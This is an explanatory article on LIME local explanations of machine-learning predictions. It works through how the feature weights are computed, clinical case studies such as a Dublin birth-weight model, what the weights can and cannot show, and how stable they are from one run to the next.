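# LIME explanations as case stories: how single predictions are explained and what can be inferred from them

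## Single predictions explained as case stories

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) is a method for explaining a machine-learning model's predictions one at a time. For each prediction, it produces a short list of the inputs that mattered most, with a number showing how strongly each raised or lowered the result. Researchers often write up two or three of these lists as stories about particular people, such as why the model predicted that a patient would fall ill or a borrower would default.

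A predictive model is a rule that a computer derives from past cases and then applies to new ones. The recorded facts about a case are its features. For a pregnant woman, these might be her age, her white cell count and the measurements from an ultrasound scan. The model turns them into a prediction, usually a probability. Some models are simple enough to understand by reading them, such as a score that adds two points for high blood pressure and one for smoking. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, is much harder to read, and so is a large neural network. Such models are called black-box models because the people who use them generally know little beyond what went in and what came out.

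LIME gives local explanations of black-box models. A local explanation accounts for the model's prediction in one case, or instance, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all cases, for example which features matter most overall. The two can differ and both be correct. A hospital model might depend heavily on age in general but hardly use it for a forty-year-old whose blood test is far out of range.

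### The doctor and the flu prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the University of Washington paper that introduced LIME, separates trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. In its example of the first, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME shows the doctor a few of the patient's symptoms with their weights. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor then uses their own knowledge of flu to decide whether to accept the prediction. To find the weights, LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record and fits a simple model to the black-box model's predictions for them. This makes LIME "model-agnostic", meaning that it works with any model that returns a prediction.

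All the medical knowledge in this sketch comes from the doctor. The list is evidence that the model counted sneezing toward flu, but it doesn't show whether sneezing is actually a sign of flu.

Ribeiro and colleagues held that a single explanation is not enough to justify trust in a whole model. They proposed showing the user several explained instances, which a procedure called submodular pick (SP-LIME) selects so that together they cover the important features. A single explanation can still give reason to distrust a model. One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. The explanation of one message raised suspicion because it gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with religion. A count in the training data then showed the extent of the problem, with "Posting"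 appearing in 22% of the messages and 99% of those belonging to the atheism class. A sensible-looking explanation is not comparably strong evidence in a model's favour, since the prediction for the next message might have depended on "Posting".

### How widely researchers use LIME

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers citing the original LIME paper by January 2025, and they list applications in healthcare, finance and manufacturing. Citations measure attention more than use, but reviews that record which method each study applied also place LIME among the leading methods, usually behind SHAP, which divides the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) covers 512 articles, of which 53% gave only local explanations and 29% gave both local and global ones.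 SHAP and LIME were the most common local methods. Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in healthcare*, found SHAP in 21 and LIME in about 11 of 36 healthcare studies from 2020 to 2025.

The share of studies that use LIME varies widely between fields. In *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models*, which covers depression detection, 15% of the studies used LIME and another 5% used it with SHAP. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* records only one LIME study among 22 with explanation methods, and *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* one among 61. Of the 15 language technology practitioners interviewed in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight had used SHAP-based methods and seven had used LIME. One possible reason for SHAP's lead, at least in anaesthesia research, is that LIME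 can give different lists for the same patient when it is run again, as *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* notes.

When papers do use LIME, they usually use it to explain individual cases. *Explainable Ensemble Boosting Framework for Chronic Disease Risk Prediction*, for example, uses SHAP to explain its heart disease, lung cancer and diabetes models overall, and LIME to explain "selected individual observations".

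Few researchers test the explanations they publish. *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that more than 58% of the articles it reviewed did not evaluate their explanations, and 20% relied on anecdotal evidence. Aravindkumar and colleagues found much the same in studies of diagnosis, where any evaluation tended to consist of descriptive summaries, feedback from a few clinicians or isolated case illustrations. Researchers therefore often use a case narrative (a written account of one instance built on its feature weights) both to explain a prediction and as proof that the explanation method works.

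### Two pregnancies in Dublin

*Towards an explainable clinical decision support system for large-for-gestational-age births* (Du, Rafferty and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both jobs. A baby is large for gestational age (LGA) when its birth weight is above the 90th centile for the length of the pregnancy. Such births carry a higher risk of complications, such as the baby's shoulder getting trapped in the birth canal. The researchers wanted to predict LGA births at about 21 weeks, early enough to intervene. They had data on 465 women with overweight or obesity who had taken part in a trial at the National Maternity Hospital in Dublin. Of these women, 52 had an LGA baby.

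They built two models with five features each. Model 1, a random forest for white Irish residents, used the mother's age, a deprivation index for her area, the gestational age at the scan, and the centiles of the fetus's head and abdominal circumferences. Model 2 was meant for women of any ethnicity and region. It used the mother's age, the gestational age at the scan, the mother's upper arm circumference, her white cell count and the width of the fetal head (the biparietal diameter). On 116 women held back for testing, Model 1 reached an AUC of 0.75 and Model 2 an AUC of 0.57. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen LGA birth above a randomly chosen other birth, so guessing would score 0.5.

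From the test set Du and colleagues then took two women, one who had an LGA baby and one who did not. Both models had classified both women correctly, which the researchers gave as a reason for regarding them as valid case studies. They wanted to see how extreme values affect the predicted risk, and which features acted in opposite directions in the two cases and so accounted for the different predictions. By "extreme" they meant a value in roughly the top or bottom quarter of the data. The main effects that they describe are these:

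| Feature | Woman with an LGA baby | Woman with a non-LGA baby |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1: abdominal circumference centile | 82, raises | 86, raises |
| Model 1: head circumference centile | 67, raises | 66, lowers |
| Model 1: deprivation index | 11.4, raises | −16, lowers |
| Model 2: white cell count (10⁹/L) | 8.2, raises | 6.7, lowers |
| Model 2: biparietal diameter (mm) | 45.4, lowers | 53, raises |
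| Model 2: upper arm circumference (cm) | 35.9, raises | 31.9, lowers |

Abdominal circumference pushed Model 1's prediction up for both women, so the researchers attributed the difference between them to head circumference and the deprivation index. The head circumferences are one centile apart, but the cut-off for an extreme value falls between them, so 67 counts as "extremely high" and 66 as normal, and the two values carry LIME weights of opposite sign. An obstetrician would be unlikely to see any difference between these two fetuses on that measurement. Perhaps the random forest's prediction changes sharply at that point, or perhaps the contrast comes from how the software groups values before it computes the weights. The two lists are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Du and colleagues judged the feature effects to be "rational" and concluded that LIME performs well in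 explaining their models.

### The appeal of a single case

Researchers understandably present their models through single cases, because a woman with a handful of measurements resembles the patients clinicians see every day, while an AUC of 0.75 means little to most clinicians. LIME addresses the question "why did this patient receive this prediction", as *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) words it, and a patient is likely to ask the same thing. The answer is short and takes little statistics to understand. Clinicians can read the weights as factors pushing the prediction towards or away from a class, as *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* notes.

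An expert can also check a case. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome. This would be hard to notice in the raw data or the predictions, but a doctor who saw the ID number among the reasons for a prediction would know at once that something had gone wrong.

This kind of check is limited because the expert compares the list with medical knowledge, whereas the list is supposed to describe the model. If the model is bad, an accurate list should look odd, and a list can look reasonable while misdescribing the model. When Du and colleagues found the effects rational, they showed that the lists agreed with expectation, which is weaker than showing that they were faithful to the random forest. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 studies, makes the general point that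 using SHAP or LIME did not in itself establish that the explanations were clinically meaningful, stable or useful.

### Four claims in one story

The language of case narratives makes it easy to say more than the weights support. In the births study an extremely high abdominal circumference centile "largely increases the LGA risk". What LIME estimated was an effect on the model's predicted probability, and a reader could be forgiven for taking the sentence as a statement about babies. Applied to the head circumference, the same form of words could carry any of four claims:

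1. For this woman, a head circumference at the 67th centile raised the probability that the model predicted.
2. The model generally predicts higher probabilities for fetuses with larger heads.
3. Among women like these, LGA births are more common when the fetus has a larger head at 21 weeks.
4. A change that made heads larger would produce more LGA births, or growth in head size over the years has already done so.

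Any of these could be true while the others are false, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim about this prediction concerns only the model and one set of inputs. Supporting it would require showing that LIME's simple model matches the black-box model for inputs close to this woman's (local fidelity) and that recomputing the weights gives the same result (stability). The claim could be true even if the model predicted every birth outcome wrongly.

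A claim about the model requires evidence of how it behaves over many women. Du and colleagues had some such evidence, though not from LIME. They ranked the features by their contribution to the model, and maternal age came first for both models. They also reported that Model 1 correctly identified 85% of the LGA births in the test set and 62% of the others. The test set had 13 LGA births and 103 others, so the model raised about 11 correct alarms and 39 false ones. The first woman in the case study was one of the correct alarms, and a reader could not infer the number of false ones from her story.

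Conclusions about a population need data on women and their babies from a sample that represents that population. In the Dublin data, the head circumference centile averaged 59.9 for LGA births and 49.8 for the rest, so the group averages agree with the story on this feature. White cell count contributed heavily to the contrast between the two women in Model 2, but the group averages were 8.92 and 8.74, a small difference given a standard deviation of nearly 2 within each group. Maternal age, the top-ranked feature, averaged 32.7 years in one group and 32.5 in the other. Age may still help a model in combination with other features, or because the LGA mothers' ages were less spread out, but its high rank does not mean that mothers of large babies were appreciably older. The Dublin figures also may not hold for other groups of women. Model 1's AUC fell to 0.62 on 302 women from an earlier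 trial at the same hospital, all of whom had previously had a baby of more than 4 kg.

Claims about causes and about change over time need the most evidence. Du and colleagues begin with such a claim, that LGA births have become more common in many countries since the late twentieth century, partly because mothers' body mass index has risen. They rightly base this on earlier research into birth trends, because their own cases could not have shown it. Body mass index is not a feature of either final model, and every woman in their sample had an index of at least 25. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology* warns that applying feature-attribution methods to observational data can encourage people to read too much into associations that are not causal. The usual remedy is a randomised experiment. The Dublin women had been in one, which compared a programme of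 diet and exercise with standard care, but the researchers pooled the two groups for prediction and did not account for the programme's effect.

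## How LIME calculates feature weights for one prediction

LIME makes altered copies of the instance, called perturbed samples, and fits a simple model, called the local surrogate, to the black-box model's outputs on them. The weights in a case narrative are the surrogate's coefficients. Knab and colleagues divide the process into four steps: generating features, generating samples, fitting the surrogate and displaying its coefficients. Much of what makes a weight hard to interpret comes from the first two steps.

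### The yes/no version of a case

Black-box models often take inputs that people cannot read. A text classifier may turn each word into a long list of numbers, and an image classifier takes three colour values for every pixel. LIME therefore describes the instance a second time, as a row of ones and zeros. For a text, each position stands for a word and is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing. For an image, each position stands for a superpixel, a patch of adjoining pixels of similar colour. For a table of numbers, each position normally stands for a column, and 1 means the value lies in the same range as the instance's value. The instance itself is always a row of ones.

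Ribeiro and colleagues write x for the instance in the model's input format and x′ for its yes/no version. A perturbed sample also has these two forms, z and z′. LIME needs both because the black-box model f can only process z, while the surrogate g takes z′ as input.

The yes/no version limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The presence or absence of patches cannot explain that prediction, because the tone covers the whole picture.

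### Making the altered copies

To explain a prediction about a text, LIME randomly chooses how many distinct words to remove and then which ones (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). It deletes every occurrence of each chosen word. *LIME*, a textbook chapter on the method, gives the example of a decision tree that classified the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" as spam. Of the five altered copies printed in the chapter, the two that kept "channel!" had a spam probability of 0.99 and the three that lost it had 0.17, whichever other words were missing. LIME therefore gave "channel!" a large weight. For the harmless comment "PSY is a good guy", no removal changed the prediction, so every weight was zero.

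For an image, LIME switches each superpixel off with probability one half. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) explain in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that, by default, LIME does this by painting the superpixel in its own average colour. They point out that if a superpixel is already close to a single colour, switching it off hardly alters the picture, so its weight can be near zero even when it matters to the prediction.

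Tables are harder because LIME can't just remove a value, such as a patient's age, from a record. Instead, it replaces the value with one drawn to resemble the training data. For a categorical column, such as type of employment, it draws each category as often as it occurs in that data. For a numeric column, it uses the quartile method described later.

LIME draws each column separately. Gruber explains in *LIME and Sampling* that this loses the correlations between columns, so some copies describe cases that could not exist. In the Dublin births study, separate draws can pair the earliest scan date with the widest fetal head. The model still returns a probability for that copy, and this probability influences the weights. Gruber warns that many such copies close to the instance could distort the fit, although he did not encounter this problem in his own work.

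The copies also cover the whole range of the training data instead of clustering around the instance. The textbook chapter calls this "problematic", but adds that a wide spread makes it more likely that some copies receive a different prediction, which LIME needs in order to learn anything. According to LIME's official documentation, an option to centre the copies on the instance is off by default, and the default number of copies is 5,000 for texts and tables and 1,000 for images. On a laptop in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds using 5,000 copies, while explaining one image prediction by a large neural network took about ten minutes.

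### Weighting the copies

A copy that differs from the instance in nearly everything is poor evidence about the instance. LIME therefore gives each copy a proximity weight:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between the copy and the instance, and σ is the kernel width. A copy identical to the instance has a proximity weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows, more quickly when σ is small. These proximity weights are used only to calculate the LIME weights, which belong to features and appear in the explanation.

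For texts, the software uses the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two rows of numbers. Mardaoui and Garreau show that the proximity weight then depends only on the share of distinct words removed. With the default width, their formula gives a weight of about 0.50 to a copy missing half of its distinct words and about 0.02 to a copy missing nine-tenths.

For tables, D² is the number of columns in which the copy has left the instance's range. The documentation sets the default width at 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives a slightly larger figure, the square root of 0.75 times the number of columns, and writes the kernel with 2ν² in place of σ², where ν is the width. With that kernel and the documented width, a copy that has left the instance's range in every column still has a weight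 of 0.41, compared with 1 for a copy that matches the instance's range in every column. These weights are the same however many columns there are, so the default explanation of a table row is only loosely local.

### The objective and the choice of K features

LIME chooses the surrogate by solving a minimisation problem, which Ribeiro and colleagues write in this form:

explanation(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

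G is the set of surrogates that LIME may choose from, usually all linear formulas. L is the loss, which measures how badly g reproduces f near x. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, since a formula with hundreds of terms would explain little to anyone. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the copies:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

For each copy, f(z) is the black-box model's answer, g(z′) is the surrogate's answer, and πₓ(z) is the copy's proximity weight. If the task is classification, f(z) is the probability of one class, and LIME explains each class separately. With a linear surrogate,

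g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + …

where w₀ is the intercept and w₁, w₂ and so on are the LIME weights.

In the 2016 paper, the complexity penalty Ω(g) is zero if the formula has at most K features and infinite if it has more. The user picks K, so in practice LIME minimises only the loss, as noted in the textbook chapter.

Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues use a shortcut called K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets weak ones to exactly zero. K-Lasso relaxes the penalty until K features have non-zero coefficients, then discards those coefficients and refits the K features by weighted least squares without the penalty.

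The software's defaults differ from this. According to the documentation, if the user asks for six features or fewer, LIME adds them one at a time (forward selection). For more than six, it fits all the features together and keeps those whose coefficient times original value is largest in absolute value. Lasso is optional. The final fit uses ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients slightly, but Garreau and von Luxburg found the results indistinguishable from ordinary least squares at the default sample size. Researchers who report using LIME "with default settings" have therefore followed a somewhat different procedure from the one in the paper they cite.

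### A loan application worked by hand

In an invented example, a bank's model predicts a 0.90 probability that an applicant with a steady job (feature 1) and low debt (feature 2) will repay a loan. The two features have only four possible combinations, so each one can serve as a copy. If D² is the number of features removed and σ² is 1, the proximity weights are 1, e⁻¹ and e⁻² for copies with zero, one and two features removed.

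| Steady job | Low debt | Model's answer | D² | Proximity weight | Surrogate's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.135 | −0.01 |

LIME has to find the w₀, w₁ and w₂ that minimise

1.000(0.9 − w₀ − w₁ − w₂)² + 0.368(0.3 − w₀ − w₁)² + 0.368(0.4 − w₀ − w₂)² + 0.135(0.2 − w₀)²

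There is a quick way to do it here. Each removal multiplies the proximity weight by the same factor, 0.368, so low-debt copies make up the same weighted share of the copies with a steady job as of those without one. The weight for a steady job is then the difference between two weighted averages of the model's answers:

- With a steady job: (1.000 × 0.9 + 0.368 × 0.3) / 1.368 = 0.739
- Without a steady job: (0.368 × 0.4 + 0.135 × 0.2) / 0.503 = 0.346

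The difference is 0.39. The same calculation for low debt gives 0.49, and the intercept that fits best with these two weights is about −0.01. The surrogate is therefore

g = −0.01 + 0.39 × (steady job) + 0.49 × (low debt)

For the applicant it gives 0.87, where the model gives 0.90.

The small gap arises because the two features interact in the model. A steady job adds 0.50 to the probability when debt is low and only 0.10 when it is not. A linear surrogate can give the job only one weight, and 0.39 is an average of the two effects, weighted 73% to the first and 27% to the second. Without the job, this applicant's predicted probability would fall by 0.50, not 0.39.

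The usual measure of fit barely reflects this. The surrogate's weighted R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that it reproduces, is 0.93. Its worst error is a negative probability for the copy with neither feature, but that copy has the smallest proximity weight.

If the bank had asked for one feature (K = 1), LIME would have kept low debt, still with a weight of 0.49. The intercept would have risen to 0.27, and the surrogate's prediction for the applicant would have dropped to 0.77. The explanation would have omitted the applicant's job, even though it is worth 0.50 to this applicant.

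Using a decision tree with four end points as the surrogate would remove the compromise, because it would match all four of the model's answers exactly. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes decision trees as a typical alternative to the linear formula, because they are readable and can follow a more complicated local pattern. But the tree would not give the bank a single number for each feature, which is what most case narratives report.

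Real runs draw their copies at random from far more combinations, so their weights also vary somewhat from one run to the next.

### Numerical columns cut into quartiles

The features in the loan example were already yes or no, but most columns in medical and financial data contain numbers, which the software converts into ranges. By default, according to its documentation, LIME divides every non-categorical column into quartiles, four ranges that each hold about a quarter of the training data. Users can choose ten ranges, supply their own, or turn this step off.

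According to Garreau and von Luxburg, LIME picks one of the four ranges with equal probability for each column of each copy. It then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the range's edges. (The R version draws evenly across the range, according to Gruber.) The black-box model receives the drawn value, while the surrogate receives only a 1 if the range contains the instance's own value and a 0 otherwise.

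The gain is readability. An explanation can state that "age between 30 and 41" raised the prediction, which many people find easier than a coefficient per year of age. The cost shows up in the simplest model possible, one whose prediction equals its single input, f(x) = x, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The slope is 1 everywhere. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that with many copies the weight settles at the model's coefficient times a difference: the average value in the instance's range minus the average value in the other ranges. This gives four different weights:

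| Instance's range | Average in that range | Average in the other three | LIME weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 | −0.50 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.542 | −0.17 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.458 | +0.17 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.875 | 0.375 | +0.50 |

A case with x = 0.49 has a weight of −0.17 and a case with x = 0.51 has a weight of +0.17, though the model's predictions for them are almost identical. Cases at 0.26 and 0.49 have the same weight, though their predictions are much further apart. The minus sign means that predictions in the case's range of x are lower, on average, than predictions in the other three ranges. It does not mean that a higher x would lower the prediction, since in this model a higher x always raises it.

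Changing the number of ranges can reduce a feature's weight to zero. With five ranges instead of four, a feature whose value falls between 0.4 and 0.6 averages 0.5 both within that range and across the others, so its weight is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a linear model of ten features. For an instance in the middle of the data, moving from four ranges to five brought all ten weights close to zero, although the model stayed the same.

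The quartile method could also explain why, in the Dublin births study, head circumferences just either side of the cut-off for an "extremely high" value had weights of opposite sign. With a straight-line model and evenly spread data, the sign would change at the median. Something more is needed to make it change near the top quarter, but the random forest's predictions need not jump suddenly there. Suppose they were flat over the lower three-quarters of head sizes and then rose gently, averaging 0.12 higher in the top quarter. A woman just above the cut-off would have a weight of about +0.12. A woman just below it would have a weight of about −0.04, because LIME compares her range with the other three, one of which has higher predictions. The model's predictions for the two women could still be nearly equal.

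### The theory of the weights

Researchers used LIME for several years before anyone worked out what its weights converge to. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) started with linear models, the easiest case, because a method that fails there can hardly be trusted with a neural network. They simplified LIME by assuming normally distributed data and measuring distance between the actual values instead of the yes/no rows.

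Garreau and von Luxburg found that each weight is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, so features that the model ignores have a weight of zero, apart from noise. But the constant of proportionality differs between features, because it depends on where the instance's value lies. In one test, the model was 10x₁ − 10x₂, so the two features had effects of equal size, and the data had eight further features that the model did not use. The weights for x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1, and the other eight were near zero. A reader would pick out the right two features but wrongly conclude that the first mattered almost three times as much as the second. Garreau and von Luxburg advised against taking the size of the coefficients too seriously. They also showed that an unlucky kernel width can make an important feature disappear from the explanation, and that the surrogate's prediction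 for the instance is generally somewhat off, however many copies LIME draws.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* extended the analysis to the default software and to any model with bounded predictions. With enough copies, the weights settle at values that a formula gives in advance. When the kernel is wide, the formula is short:

wⱼ = p/(p − 1) × (average of f with feature j in the instance's range − average of f over all copies)

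Here p is the number of ranges. For the lowest quartile in the example above, this is 4/3 × (0.125 − 0.5), or −0.50 again. Several properties follow from the full formula:

- Two instances that fall in the same ranges on every column have the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model's predictions for them differ.
- Features that the model does not use have a weight of zero, for non-linear models as well as linear ones.
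- If a model is a sum of smaller models, its weights are the sums of theirs. A random forest averages its trees, so its explanation is the average of the explanations of the trees.

Garreau and von Luxburg found that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the data into boxes, as decision trees do. This matters for case narratives because many of them are about random forests, which are made up of decision trees.

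The distortion in the quartile example comes from cutting the columns into quartiles, not from fitting a line. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME recovers a linear model's coefficients exactly if it leaves the columns uncut, the features are independent and normally distributed, and the sample is large enough. Few real datasets come close to meeting these assumptions. Still, the theorem is a reason to try leaving the columns uncut when a researcher wants a weight to represent an effect per unit.

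The quartile problem does not arise for texts and images because their features are already either present or absent. Mardaoui and Garreau found that for a linear text model, a word's weight is roughly the model's coefficient multiplied by the word's TF-IDF score, which is high when the word is frequent in the document and rare in the wider collection. For simple decision trees, the words that determine the prediction have large weights.

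Garreau and Mardaoui tested a model that detects a fixed shape, outputting 1 if all the shape's pixels are lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel has a weight of about 1. If it is spread over p superpixels, each has a weight of about 1/2^(p−1), so a shape across three superpixels gives each a weight of about 0.25. Removing any one of the three would change the model's output from 1 to 0. Their weights are small because each superpixel only affects the output in copies where the other two are still switched on, which is a quarter of them.

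The shape detector illustrates a more general result. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that when all copies count equally, a feature's weight equals its Banzhaf value, a quantity from the theory of voting power. This is the average change in the model's answer from adding the feature, taken over every combination of the other features. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that with an extremely narrow kernel, the weight reflects only the effect of removing that feature from the intact instance. For the loan applicant, the equal-count weights would be 0.30 for the job and 0.40 for low debt, and the narrow-kernel weights would be 0.50 and 0.60. All four numbers describe the bank's model correctly. The weights calculated earlier, 0.39 for the job and 0.49 for low debt, each lie between the two extremes because the kernel used there was neither flat nor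 extremely narrow.

Most of these results assume many copies and no selection of K features. They describe the values that the weights tend towards, so the weights in a single published list may differ from them.

### What a weight means

A LIME weight is roughly the average difference in the model's output between copies of the instance that keep a feature and copies that change it. The other features vary too, and copies closer to the instance count for more. Depending on the data, changing a feature means deleting a word, painting a patch of an image in one colour, or replacing a value with one from any of the other three quartiles. A narrative based on the weight is incomplete unless it says how the feature was changed.

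Under the default settings, a feature's weight may differ in sign from the gradient, the rate at which the prediction changes as the feature moves slightly away from its present value. This happens for half of the cases in the f(x) = x example. The two can be proportional or even equal when columns are not cut into ranges and the kernel is suitable. Under the default settings, then, "her white cell count lowered the risk" describes the effect of the range that the count falls in, and a clinician cannot infer from it what the model would predict if the count rose a little.

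The weights also don't divide the prediction into shares, so a statement such as "low debt accounted for half of the score" has no basis in a LIME list. The applicant's weights add up to 0.88, but the model's prediction is only 0.70 higher for this applicant (0.90) than for one with neither feature (0.20). Adding the intercept to the weights gives 0.87, which is the surrogate's prediction, not the model's. SHAP values are designed to add up to the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline. If the baseline were the applicant with neither feature, SHAP would assign 0.30 to the job and 0.40 to low debt, for a total of 0.70.

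The most consequential misreading of a LIME explanation is to treat it as causal. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, write that most explanations of machine-learning models are not causal, and that users need to be told so explicitly. They distinguish explanations that people can act on from explanations that describe causes. If the applicant lost the steady job and the bank updated the record, the model's answer would fall from 0.90 to 0.40, and the bank might well refuse the loan. The drop would not show that the applicant had become less likely to repay. The model could have learned the pattern from past borrowers whose steady jobs went along with savings, family support or age, in which case the job itself might make little difference to repayment.

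## Checking whether repeated runs give the same explanation

A published LIME list usually comes from a single run with a few thousand perturbed copies of the input. A second run on the same prediction, with the same model and settings, draws new copies and can return different weights, a different order or even different features. Someone writing a case narrative therefore needs to know how much of the list would stay the same in a rerun.

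### New copies, new weights

A trained model normally gives the same answer to the same input, so the variation between runs comes from the copies that LIME draws. For most models, a different set of copies can change the explanation. It would make almost no difference for a model that only added up separate effects of yes/no features, because any varied set of copies would lead to the same line. In the loan example, the job's weight of 0.39 was an average of a large effect when debt was low and a small one when it was not. If a run drew more low-debt copies, raising their weighted share from 73% to 78%, the job's weight would be about 0.41. With numerical columns, the values LIME draws within each range also vary by chance.

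Experiments have found that LIME's explanations are stable for some predictions and very unstable for others. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues had described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights the copies by proximity. These weights limit the influence of distant copies, where a straight line may fit the model badly. But LIME draws the nearby copies at random too, and if most copies count for little, fewer are left to average out the chance differences.

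### How often two features change places

The standard error of a weight is how much it typically varies from run to run. Suppose that two features would have weights of 0.10 and 0.09 if LIME drew unlimited copies, and that with 5,000 copies each weight has an independent standard error of 0.01. The standard error of the gap between them is then √(0.01² + 0.01²), or 0.014, which is larger than the gap. If the errors follow a bell curve, the weaker feature gets the larger weight in about 24% of runs, and two runs rank the features differently about 36% of the time.

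Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of copies, so halving them takes four times as many:

| Copies | Standard error of each weight | Runs with the order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.010 | 24% |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 8% |
| 125,000 | 0.002 | 0.02% |

With 25 times as many copies, a swap happens about once in 5,000 runs, but this rate depends on the gap between the true weights. If they were 0.100 and 0.099, the order would still be wrong in 36% of runs with 125,000 copies.

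### Different lists from similar weights

A swap matters more when LIME shows only K features. If the cutoff falls between these two features, 24% of runs show the weaker one and leave out the stronger one. The reader then gets a different reason for the prediction, although the weights have barely changed.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, isolated the effect of selection with the simple model x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.70x₃, using three independent features and no noise. A least-squares fit on all three features would recover these coefficients exactly in every run. But when they drew 1,000 points and used Lasso to add the features one at a time, x₃ entered before x₂ in roughly 20% of runs. A two-feature explanation would therefore have included x₁ and x₃ in about a fifth of the runs, and x₁ and x₂ in the others.

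At each step, Lasso adds the feature most correlated with what the surrogate has not yet explained. Early on, that remainder contains most of the real effects, so a minor feature can correlate with it by chance and be added too soon. Forward selection has a similar weakness, because an early mistake can affect every later choice.

### Results from repeated runs

Zhou and colleagues then repeated LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset with 569 records and 30 features. The black-box model was a random forest of 500 trees, and each run used 1,000 copies and selected five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied between runs.

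A further test with 20 runs measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features two lists share by the number that appear in either. Every run had the same top two features, but pairs of runs agreed on which came first only 61% of the time. This means that one feature came first in 15 runs and the other in five, close to the swap rate in the worked example.

Their results for lists of five features differ widely between models and datasets. The last column converts the average Jaccard index into the approximate number of features that two runs have in common:

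| Prediction explained | Average Jaccard index | Features shared, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, random forest, one case | 0.59 | 3.7 |
| Breast cancer, neural network, one case | 0.55 | 3.5 |
| Breast cancer, support vector machine, one case | 0.18 | 1.5 |
| Breast cancer, random forest, 50 cases | 0.80 | 4.4 |
| Sepsis, neural network, 50 cases | 0.34 | 2.5 |

The sepsis model used 25 measurements at each of 24 hours, so LIME had to choose five features out of 600. All these runs used 1,000 copies, while the software's default for tables is 5,000. With the default, the standard errors would have been a little under half as large, and the lists would presumably have agreed more often.

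In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) separate three sources of uncertainty: the random draw of copies, the choice of settings such as the sample size, and differences between cases in how credible the explanation makes the model look. To study the first, they ran LIME 100 times per case and counted how often each feature was selected. For one newsgroup message, the same three words ("crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom") were selected every time. Explanations of a model that imitated COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, also hardly varied. On artificial data and on messages about Christianity and atheism, the selected features differed between runs.

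For text, Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, set a baseline by rerunning LIME on the same document with the same classifier. They varied the sample size from 1,000 to 7,000 copies and compared each explanation with one made from the default 5,000. Average similarity was 82% for sentences of about 11 tokens (words or parts of words), 84% for symptom descriptions of about 29, and 71.5% for film reviews of about 230. In longer documents, LIME must estimate weights for more words from the same number of copies. When only the random draw changed, with 4,500 copies per run, a review kept about 83% of its top five words. Burger and colleagues also argue that earlier research using only 500 copies greatly overestimated LIME's instability. Rewording a document while keeping its meaning can also change the explanation, but that is a separate problem from variation between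 runs on the same text.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people, with five runs per person, 5,000 copies per run and 12 features. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944, where 1 means an identical order, and the typical pair of runs agreed completely on the top three features. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) also found fairly high agreement for images. With 10 explanations for each of 100 images, the average Kendall's W for the ten most important superpixels was 0.889, on a scale from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (complete agreement).

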